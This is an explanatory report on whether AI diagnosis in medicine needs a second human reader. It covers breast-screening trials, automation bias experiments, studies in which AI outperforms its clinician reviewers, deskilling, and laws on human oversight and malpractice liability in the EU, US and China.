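If AI replaces the second reader, humans still have to decide what to do when the AI and the first reader disagree. Most studies of old mammograms simulate that decision. Warren and colleagues instead had 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. The readers could see the earlier opinions and the AI's marks.

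The study had two arms made up of the same women. The human arm used two readers' decisions from years earlier, and the AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second's with the AI's. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every recall. In the AI arm, 88% of women therefore had one human reader, and almost 12% had three, counting the two arbitrators. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, a woman could be recalled without a second clinician's opinion if the first reader and the AI agreed.

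After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed over 39 months, including those found at the next screen. The AI arm easily met the preset margin of five percentage points. That margin was generous, since it allowed for about 36 additional missed cancers among the 723 in the study, but the actual result makes more than about five unlikely.

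The arbitrators were most useful for preventing needless recalls. If the service had recalled every woman the first reader or the AI flagged, it would have recalled about 5,300 women without cancer. Arbitration cut this to about 1,400. The AI wrongly flagged a healthy woman 3,124 times, and the arbitrators overruled it in 2,307 of those cases.

But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 later appeared between screens, and 52 were found at the next screen. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers that the original screening missed, and the human arm flagged about 51. After arbitration, the totals fell to about 31 and 21, so most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared.

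Not all 93 were real losses. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so it was right about the woman only by luck, and the arbitrators had good reason to reject its marks. In 24, it had marked only the tumour. In the other 24, it had marked a tumour but also something harmless, or had found only one of several tumours.

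The arbitrators had a difficult job. In about 93% of the cases they saw, the woman did not have cancer. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every woman with cancer they wrongly cleared after an AI alarm. Many also compared the mammogram with earlier ones, which the software could not do. An abnormality that had not changed in three years would reassure most readers, and they would usually be right.

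Arbitrators may also demand stronger evidence from software than from a colleague. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues), a follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, but the arbitrators may also have recalled women flagged by the AI only when the abnormality was obvious, in which case they probably dismissed some subtle cancers.

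The London results suggest that what a second human reader contributes varies greatly from case to case. When neither the first reader nor the AI flags anything, the second reader rarely finds a cancer. When they disagree, a second human opinion prevents thousands of needless recalls but also causes some cancers to be missed. If a law required a second reading of every case, most of the extra reading time would go to the women who benefit least from it.

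### What EDITH could settle

EDITH is far larger than any of these studies, with about 220,000 women planned for each of its three groups. Recruitment began in November at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, and four AI companies are taking part, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Under the trial's registration, enrolment was due to start in May 2026 and end in November 2028, so the results may also come later than planned.

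The researchers will randomly assign one AI system to each centre, which will run all three pathways. This should help them separate the effect of a product from the effect of how a centre uses it. British women are screened every three years and most Swedish women every one and a half to two, so missed tumours in EDITH will have more time to cause symptoms. EDITH's count of interval cancers will therefore be a tougher test than MASAI's, but it cannot be complete before the end of 2031 if enrolment runs until November 2028.

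The trial's threshold for cancer detection is high. The AI-assisted pathway must find one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure the researchers took from MASAI, according to ISRCTN. A pathway that found the same number of cancers with half the readings would not meet it. Yet according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the trial, reported by Zhang, the NHS would change its screening only if evidence showed that AI-assisted reading was as safe and effective as current practice. A result of "no meaningful difference" would therefore leave room for argument about whether one reader is enough.

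EDITH has no group in which two humans and AI read every mammogram, so like MASAI it will not directly test a second-reading rule. Adding such a group would hardly have helped, because the difference would probably be too small to measure. In the three studies above, when AI was also used, the second human reader added between 0.07 and 0.33 detected cancers per 1,000 women. A trial with groups of 220,000 can measure a difference in detection only to within about 0.5 per 1,000. A randomised trial would need more than three million women in each group to reliably detect the effect seen in ScreenTrustCAD.

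The trial may still provide a better answer, because towards the end the researchers will run the competing AI systems on its stored mammograms. If these include the control group's, the researchers will have two human opinions and an AI result for the same women, as in ScreenTrustCAD, but for up to four times as many. They could then count the cancers that only the second reader found. At ScreenTrustCAD's rate there would be up to about 32, compared with eight in that study, which would allow a much firmer estimate.

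### Countries with one reader, and other diseases

In the United States, where a second-reading rule would add a reader, the German figures suggest that AI would bring most of the available benefit. An average radiologist working alone found 88 cancers. Adding a second radiologist found 17 more, adding AI found about 22 more, and adding both found 27 more. Altobelli and colleagues similarly expect AI to bring single reading in the United States up to the standard of double reading.

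The comparison overlooks that in each of the European studies, several people could discuss a case or arbitrate when the software and a human disagreed. American clinics mostly lack such a group. In a clinic with one reader, a radiologist who saw nothing on a mammogram would have to decide alone whether to recall the patient because the AI flagged the image. The London arbitrators prevented about 3,900 needless recalls but also wrongly dismissed some cancers, which shows how much depends on this decision.

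Readers and software may also vary in performance. Altobelli and colleagues describe a Korean study of 200 patients, in which AI raised the sensitivity of breast specialists from 75% to 89% and that of general radiologists from 52% to 79%. The general radiologists gained more, but they were still less sensitive than the specialists when both groups used AI. In a separate comparison, AI systems were better at distinguishing cancers from healthy breasts in Swedish mammograms (0.93) than in American ones (0.86), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

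An AI's performance can vary even between machines in the same country. Only 0.9% of the images that Google used to train its software came from Siemens equipment, which accounts for 16% of the machines in the English programme. On Siemens images, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower than the human arm's, although with only 35 cancers this could be chance. Warren and colleagues also cite a case in which a manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI system's performance. If the AI fails without anyone noticing, a second human reader keeps the service from falling back to single reading. Studies that measure average performance under close supervision capture little of this protection. Careful monitoring could provide some of it too, but only after the AI had made enough errors to reveal the problem.

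A second human reader's yield may be higher for other diseases, even if the accuracy of readers and software stays the same. In ScreenTrustCAD, the second radiologist found 3% of the cancers detected, which amounted to one per 6,950 readings because fewer than 1 in 200 women had a detected cancer. In a clinic where one patient in five has the disease, the same 3% would mean one extra diagnosis for about every 170 readings.

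Hospital scans also have a wider range of possible findings than mammograms. Breast screening software is used for the same decision as the radiologist makes, whether to recall the woman. On a chest scan, software that looks for lung nodules can't replace a second reader who might notice a broken rib or an enlarged heart. The studies above are therefore most relevant to other screening programmes that look for one disease on a standard image, much less relevant to scans with many possible findings, and even less relevant to diagnoses made in conversation.

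## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes when they check its work?

When the London arbitrators overruled the AI, they spared thousands of healthy women a recall but also cleared 93 women who had cancer. Any clinician who checks an AI system can correct a wrong answer or overturn a right one. A second-reading rule rests on the assumption that the corrections outweigh the new errors. To test this, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong.

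Suppose the AI gets a share *a* of cases right, and the clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Accuracy after the check is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The check therefore improves on the AI only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 70% of the time, the clinician must correct errors at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they spoil right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. A clinician who fixed three of the five errors in 100 cases but spoiled four of the 95 right answers would catch most of the mistakes but still lower accuracy. The formula treats every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine.

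### Reviewing mammograms marked by a person or by software

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiologists check a first opinion. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either one of five radiologists or an AI system marked suspicious areas first. Four other radiologists then reviewed the images and could accept a mark, dismiss it or add their own. All marks appeared as identical boxes, and in only a random half of the cases did the researchers tell the second reader whether a radiologist or the AI had made them.

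Each second reader assessed both breasts of all 220 women, which gave 1,760 readings.

| What the first reader did | Readings | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20, missed 32 |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 394 | Dismissed 193, accepted 201 |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | Agreed on 943, added a false alarm to 55 |
| Flagged a cancer | 316 | Accepted 303, dismissed 13 |

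Second readers corrected 48% of the errors and changed 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, so on balance the check helped. But they accepted about half of the false alarms and missed most of the cancers that the first reader had missed.

The results differed depending on whether a person or the AI had read first.

| | First reader alone | After the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
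| AI first: specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| AI first: accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist first: sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Radiologist first: specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist first: accuracy | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The second reader raised the AI's accuracy by almost seven points, but the AI and its reviewer together were still less accurate than an average radiologist working alone. This software raised many false alarms, and the reviewers removed too few of them to match the radiologist's accuracy.

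Sossavi and colleagues found that readers were less willing to accept the AI's errors than a colleague's, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. When they compared first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Readers also corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first and in 13.6% when they did not. A hospital could cheaply give its readers the same information by labelling each opinion with its source.

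Most of the advantage came from false alarms that were easy to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless specks of calcium, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses, which look more like cancer.

Second readers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, all flagged by the AI and none by a radiologist. Distrust of software cannot explain all of these dismissals, because in six cases the reader did not know that the flag came from the AI. The tumours were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. A cancer that one radiologist has noticed is almost by definition visible to radiologists, but the AI may find some that a human reviewer can't see even with a box around them. Human review may therefore discard some of the extra cancers that make the AI useful.

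The percentages would not be the same in ordinary screening. Second readers had a summary of the AI's common failures but no earlier mammograms, and they knew that the images came from a study. English services recall about 41 women per 1,000. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that readers who behaved as they did in the study would recall 208 per 1,000 in a real programme if the AI read first, and 168 if a radiologist did.

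### Blood clots in routine practice

Radiologists may check AI's work less carefully over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lung at an American hospital system, before and after the hospitals introduced AI. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second.

The radiologists may have learned from experience that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The study has no independent record of whether the radiologist or the software was right, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Fear of being sued for a missed clot could also have made radiologists more willing to accept a flag.

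Radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and death rates stayed roughly the same. This is only weak evidence that the AI made no difference. Radiologists rejected the AI's flag on 1.7% of scans, and on 1.6% they diagnosed a clot it had not flagged. These disagreements almost cancelled out, so the total could have stayed the same even if many patients got a different diagnosis. The mix of patients also changed, with the emergency department's share of scans rising from 56% to 75%.

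Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot but the AI had not, neither found one on 54% of the repeat scans. Some of those first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot in the meantime.

How much checking a scan received depended heavily on which radiologist read it. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. A second reader might even out these differences, unless the hospital paired two radiologists who both accept nearly all positive results.

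### Trials with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, and made the suggestion wrong for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

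These results look very different from the way readers corrected the AI in the study by Sossavi and colleagues. One likely reason is that the radiologists in the 2023 study had first seen ten images with only correct suggestions, which taught them to trust the system, while readers in the later study had been warned about typical failures.

Training alone doesn't ensure that physicians catch a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, they worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group could get only error-free advice, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the other group's advice.

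The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 84.9%. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases where they appeared. Many physicians still followed the chatbot, even though they were free to ignore it and had learned about its weaknesses.

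A warning attached to the particular case seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from other families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

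The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the light contributed, but it suggests that other AI systems can flag answers that clinicians should doubt. Both chatbot trials used written cases with unusually frequent errors. Physicians who see one error in 50 cases might be less alert than those in the trials, or might benefit more from a light that is almost always green.

### When the AI is better than the person checking it

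A human check can lower accuracy if the clinician is much worse at the task than the AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign of this. Physicians who could use a language model did little better than those with conventional resources, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

The pattern was similar in a study of hoarseness. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to guess the cause before anyone had looked at the patient's larynx. The clinicians heard voice recordings, saw basic patient information and chose one of seven categories, including "healthy". One to two weeks later, they saw the same cases again with their own first answer and the AI's, and could revise their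 choice.

| | Assessments | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 536 | 55.2% | 70.0% |
| AI wrong | 264 | 38.6% | 29.9% |
| All | 800 | 49.8% | 56.8% |

The AI alone was correct for 71.4% of the patients. Its accuracy was 67.0% if each patient is counted once per assessment, because clinicians assessed some patients more often than others. Clinicians with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone by either measure. They ended up right in 79 assessments where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 161 where it was right.

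In the formula, *c* and *s* were both about 30%, but *c* needed to be about twice *s*. The clinicians could hardly tell good advice from bad. When they first disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong.

All the clinicians saw the cases first without AI and then with it, so some changes may reflect second thoughts. This is unlikely to explain the harm from wrong advice. Clinicians abandoned only 5.1% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them, but switched 23.5% to the AI's wrong answer when it disagreed.

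Clinicians compared better with the AI on the most important diagnosis, which was whether a lesion was precancerous or malignant. They recognised 53.9% of these lesions before seeing the AI's answer and 75.0% afterwards, about the same as the AI alone (74.3%). After seeing the answer, their specificity was also slightly higher than the AI's (88.1% against 85.0%). A clinician working with an AI can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall but just as good at finding a particular disease.

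#### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), which announced a study in *Science*, reported a much larger gap between AI and doctors. The study tested MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses by asking questions and ordering tests, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

In the simulation described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a doctor or an AI starts with a short summary, such as a patient's age and main symptoms. They can then question a language model that has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model invents a plausible result. Once they commit to a diagnosis, another model grades it from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

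MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with access to textbooks and online references and in 22% without it. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

If the AI is right 83% of the time, a reviewer would have to correct its wrong diagnoses at almost five times the rate at which they changed right ones to wrong ones, just to keep accuracy from falling. A physician who solves only 36% of such cases alone might find that hard. But nobody in the study reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses, and recognising a good explanation is usually easier than thinking of it. A physician who would never have considered a rare infection may quickly see that it fits every symptom. The AI was better at finding diagnoses, which makes it plausible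 that physician review would lower accuracy, but the study didn't test this.

#### Whether the results would hold in a clinic

Defenders of human review can reply that the test differed from clinical practice. Journals publish cases partly because they were hard, and a generalist would normally ask a specialist for help with one. The simulated patient also gives clear answers in medical language, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. EconoTimes points out that the study compared MAI-DxO only with individual physicians and did not measure patients' outcomes.

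This reply has weakened as researchers have tested AI in conditions closer to clinical practice. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases, so its advantage extended beyond published puzzles. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently, which should be a fairer test of both.

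Another reply is that clinicians may notice the AI's rare failures. A system might confuse two patients' records or mistake a surgical clip for a tumour, and a clinician who catches that prevents serious harm, even if they also change a few right answers to wrong ones. If the errors clinicians correct would have done, on average, three times as much harm as the errors they introduce, a check that corrects two errors and introduces four is still worth having.

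The breast study partly supports this reply, because readers were best at dismissing marks on obviously harmless calcium. But they accepted most of the marks on benign masses, and the physicians in the chatbot trial followed clinically important errors. Humans seem to catch the AI's strange mistakes more reliably than its plausible ones. As AI systems improve, a smaller share of their mistakes may look strange.

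### Checking a diagnosis made in conversation

When a diagnosis doesn't involve images, a reviewer needs a way to see how the AI reached its conclusion. Google researchers designed one for AMIE, a conversational system that interviews patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history but must not give them a diagnosis or medical advice.

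After the interview, g-AMIE writes up the patient's account, any measurements, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, and it drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript and can edit any part of the write-up. The patient receives the message only if the physician approves it. If the information is inadequate, the physician can arrange a follow-up consultation instead. Since a physician already reviews the AI's work, a rule requiring a second human opinion would require another physician.

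The transcript solves part of the problem with ordinary medical notes, because the reviewer can see whether anyone asked about weight loss. But the reviewer still depends on the questions g-AMIE asked, and g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (51.7% or less) and less experienced doctors covered even fewer when they interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions.

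The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients by text. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed the results without knowing whether a human or the AI had interviewed the patient. They approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the two human groups.

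The physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. Independent evaluators judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and left it much the same in the other 43. When people had done the interview, edits helped more often, in 10 to 12 of the 60 cases. The formula would predict this, since g-AMIE's work had fewer errors for the reviewers to correct and more right answers that they could make worse.

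The numbers are small, and reviewers could improve more than the diagnosis. They often added advice about when a patient needed more urgent care, and sometimes removed details that g-AMIE had made up. In one note, g-AMIE didn't mention that the patient might need to go to hospital. That kind of omission could do more harm than a slightly worse list of diagnoses.

Even so, evaluators approved of the reviewing physician's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Most of their criticisms were about editing, and they found information lacking in just 6.7% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues caution that clinicians would probably perform better than the study suggests, because they do not normally work by text under these restrictions. The study also used an older language model, so a current system might leave reviewers even fewer errors to find.

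Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. That saving would be smaller if two physicians had to review each case, and it would disappear if the second physician had to interview the patient again.

### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can catch the AI's mistakes only if they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using data from four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

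Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, the rate fell to 22.4% among 648 patients examined with the software off. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the fall. They may have become used to waiting for the software to highlight growths and searched less actively without it.

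This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than have lost the skill. They might recover quickly if they regularly had to work without AI. AI also doesn't always harm learning, since the novices in He and colleagues' experiments benefited from it during training.

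If the effect is real, requiring a second clinician to work without AI could help, because the department would always have people practising unaided diagnosis. Rotating that role would give more clinicians the practice. Adding a second doctor who uses the same software every day would not solve the problem, because both doctors could slowly become worse at noticing what the software misses.

The colonoscopy result applies only partly to mammograms. If an endoscopist doesn't look behind a fold, they will miss any growth there, and so will anyone who reviews the recording. But if a radiologist searches a mammogram carelessly, a second reader can still check the complete image.

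### Does a second human cure automation bias or share it?

Most of these experiments tested one clinician reviewing one AI answer. Figures from Hou and colleagues give a rough estimate of what a second clinician would add. The table shows how often both clinicians in a pair would be wrong, assuming their errors were independent among the cases the AI got right and, separately, among those it got wrong.

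| Who saw the AI's answer | Both wrong when the AI was right | Both wrong when the AI was wrong | Both wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clinician | 20% | 38% | 26% |
| One of them | 13% | 43% | 23% |
| Both | 9% | 49% | 22% |

A second clinician who has seen the AI's answer is biased by it too. When the AI is wrong, two clinicians who saw its answer both get the diagnosis wrong in about half of cases, more often than two who did not see it. In practice, both would be wrong even more often, because an answer that misleads one specialist will often mislead the next.

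But overall, hiding the AI's answer from the second clinician hardly changes the result here, because the AI was right in two-thirds of cases and its advice helped in those. Hiding it helped much more in the earlier invented example of tumour detection, where clinicians became less careful when the software marked nothing. The case for a blinded second reader is therefore strongest where clinicians are good at the task without AI and tend to follow its mistakes. Where they struggle without AI, as with these voice recordings, blinding protects against the AI's errors but loses much of the benefit of its correct advice.

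In the last row of the table, at least one clinician is right in 78% of cases, but the pair still has to choose between their two answers. If neither clinician can tell when to believe the AI, they may discuss the case and choose the answer that matches the AI's.

Having the second clinician record an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't fully prevent automation bias either. The clinicians in the larynx study did this and could see their earlier answer on the screen, yet almost a quarter of those who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. But the record does preserve the original disagreement, so a rule could require a third person to review the case whenever a clinician abandons their own diagnosis for the AI's. In the study, this would have sent all 24 mistaken switches for review, along with the 94 in which the clinician was right to change.

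## What does the law require now, and who is liable when doctor and AI disagree?

No law now in force appears to require a second clinician to assess a case because AI helped to diagnose it. Several governments require people to check AI output, but the only rule that requires two people covers face recognition and similar technology. None of the medical AI rules requires more than one clinician. Germany requires two readers for every screening mammogram, with or without AI.

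| Rule | People required | What they check or decide | Does it cover diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two | A match from remote biometric identification | No |
| EU AI Act, rest of Article 14 | No set number | How the AI system operates | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | One | Records created with AI | Yes |
| US mammography regulations | One | The mammogram | Yes, with or without AI |
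| Chinese health ministry rules | One | The final diagnosis | Yes |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | One | An insurer's refusal to cover care | No |
| US authorisation of autonomous eye screening | None | Not applicable | Yes, for one eye disease |
| Model bill for US states, 2026 | None | Not applicable | Yes, if a state passes it |

### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies someone from a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a database. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

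In a recital, part of the EU law's introductory text, the legislators explained that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text). But the two people checking the match may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The rule also makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

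A medical rule copied from this provision would work badly. Requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it has the same effect as recalling a patient only when both readers agree, which reduces false alarms but increases missed disease. The provision also requires no check when the software finds no match, but missed cancers are among the cases declared clear.

The two-person rule doesn't cover diagnosis because medical AI counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale. This includes most software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support.

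Supporters of a second-reading rule could reply that a wrong cancer diagnosis also has significant consequences, so the same reasoning should apply. The comparison is stronger for a diagnosis that leads straight to surgery or a toxic drug than for a screening recall, which leads to further tests before the woman receives any treatment.

#### The general duty of oversight

Medical AI will have to meet the general requirements in the rest of Article 14. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Awareness alone may not help much, since many physicians in the chatbot trial followed the chatbot's errors despite their AI training.

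The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product or leave some of them to the "deployer", a term that covers hospitals, clinics and sometimes individual professionals (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026, *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*). Article 14 doesn't specify how many people must oversee a medical system, or require anyone to read each case. A hospital could probably comply by having one radiologist read each scan. It might even comply by having staff monitor an autonomous system that they can switch off, if other laws allow that.

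These requirements don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date they start to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. They apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the biometric systems covered by the two-person rule.

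The EU may also reduce the AI Act's requirements for medical devices before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent, Taylor Wessing reports. The European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

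### One clinician to check or decide

Texas has one of the few laws written specifically for diagnostic AI. Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law restricts that use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Physicians had to comply from 1 September 2025, as Pierce explains in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*.

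The bill was stricter as introduced. That version, also published by the Texas Legislature, required practitioners to review all information obtained through AI to ensure its accuracy. A House amendment replaced this with a requirement to review records. Under the amended wording, a risk score that influenced a radiologist but never became part of a record might not need review. A doctor might also satisfy the standards by checking that an AI-written note was complete, without checking whether its diagnosis was right. The person who reviews the record can be the same person who used the AI.

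American mammography has a stricter rule that predates modern AI. Federal regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. To stay qualified, that physician must interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years, about a tenth of what England requires of its readers. The regulations don't require a second physician, but they would probably prevent an American clinic from letting software clear mammograms on its own, as Vara's system can in Europe.

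China's health authorities also leave the decision to a human. A 2017 standard allows AI output to serve only as a reference and requires a qualified clinician to determine the final diagnosis. The 2022 rules for online medicine forbid AI software to replace the doctor in a consultation and ban automatically generated prescriptions. But a doctor who merely approves the software's answer might still comply, so the rules may not ensure a careful check.

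California's Senate Bill 1120, which has applied since January 2025, regulates health insurers, although people sometimes cite it as a law that requires human review of medical AI. Under the law, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide for an insurer to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. The law places no additional duty on a radiologist who uses AI to read a scan. It also lets software approve care without a human. A second-reading rule for diagnosis could not copy that exemption, since missing a disease can be as harmful as wrongly diagnosing one.

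### No clinician at all

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the back of the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. In its main trial, of 900 people with diabetes, sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 90%.

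A specialist examines patients with a positive result, so a human soon corrects a false alarm. Nobody has to look at the photographs of patients with a negative result, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next test. The FDA accepted this arrangement for one disease, one kind of photograph and a defined group of adults, so its decision is weak evidence that regulators would accept software working alone on a hospital scan with dozens of possible findings.

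The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, proposes going much further. Under its AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures, a state would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1, which the institute published in September. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

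A new company would get a provisional licence for two years. To keep its licence, it would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. A state with few qualified reviewers might therefore license systems it had never properly examined. But patients who relied on the service would have a legal relationship with the company as their provider, so they could hold it responsible.

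The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, opposes licensing AI as a physician. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* set out the new policy in November 2026. The AMA has a stake in this, because its members would lose work to licensed AI, but a licence also depends on things that are hard to apply to software, such as the threat of losing a career.

### How a court decides whether a doctor was negligent

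Rules about who must check the AI don't settle who pays when a patient is harmed. In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done in the same circumstances. A mistake alone doesn't prove a breach, because competent doctors also make mistakes.

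American juries listen to experts hired by each side and choose between them, while German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

AI makes it harder to compare a doctor with a competent colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that using medical AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. But a doctor who does use it may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that if AI tools become standard, doctors could also be negligent for not using them.

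Jurors already judge radiologists with hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in the Chicago area and observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even jurors can see it, and they struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. AI can make this worse. Some hospitals keep the software's marks permanently in their image archives, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist cleared a scan after the software had drawn a box around a tumour, the patient's lawyer would have the marked image.

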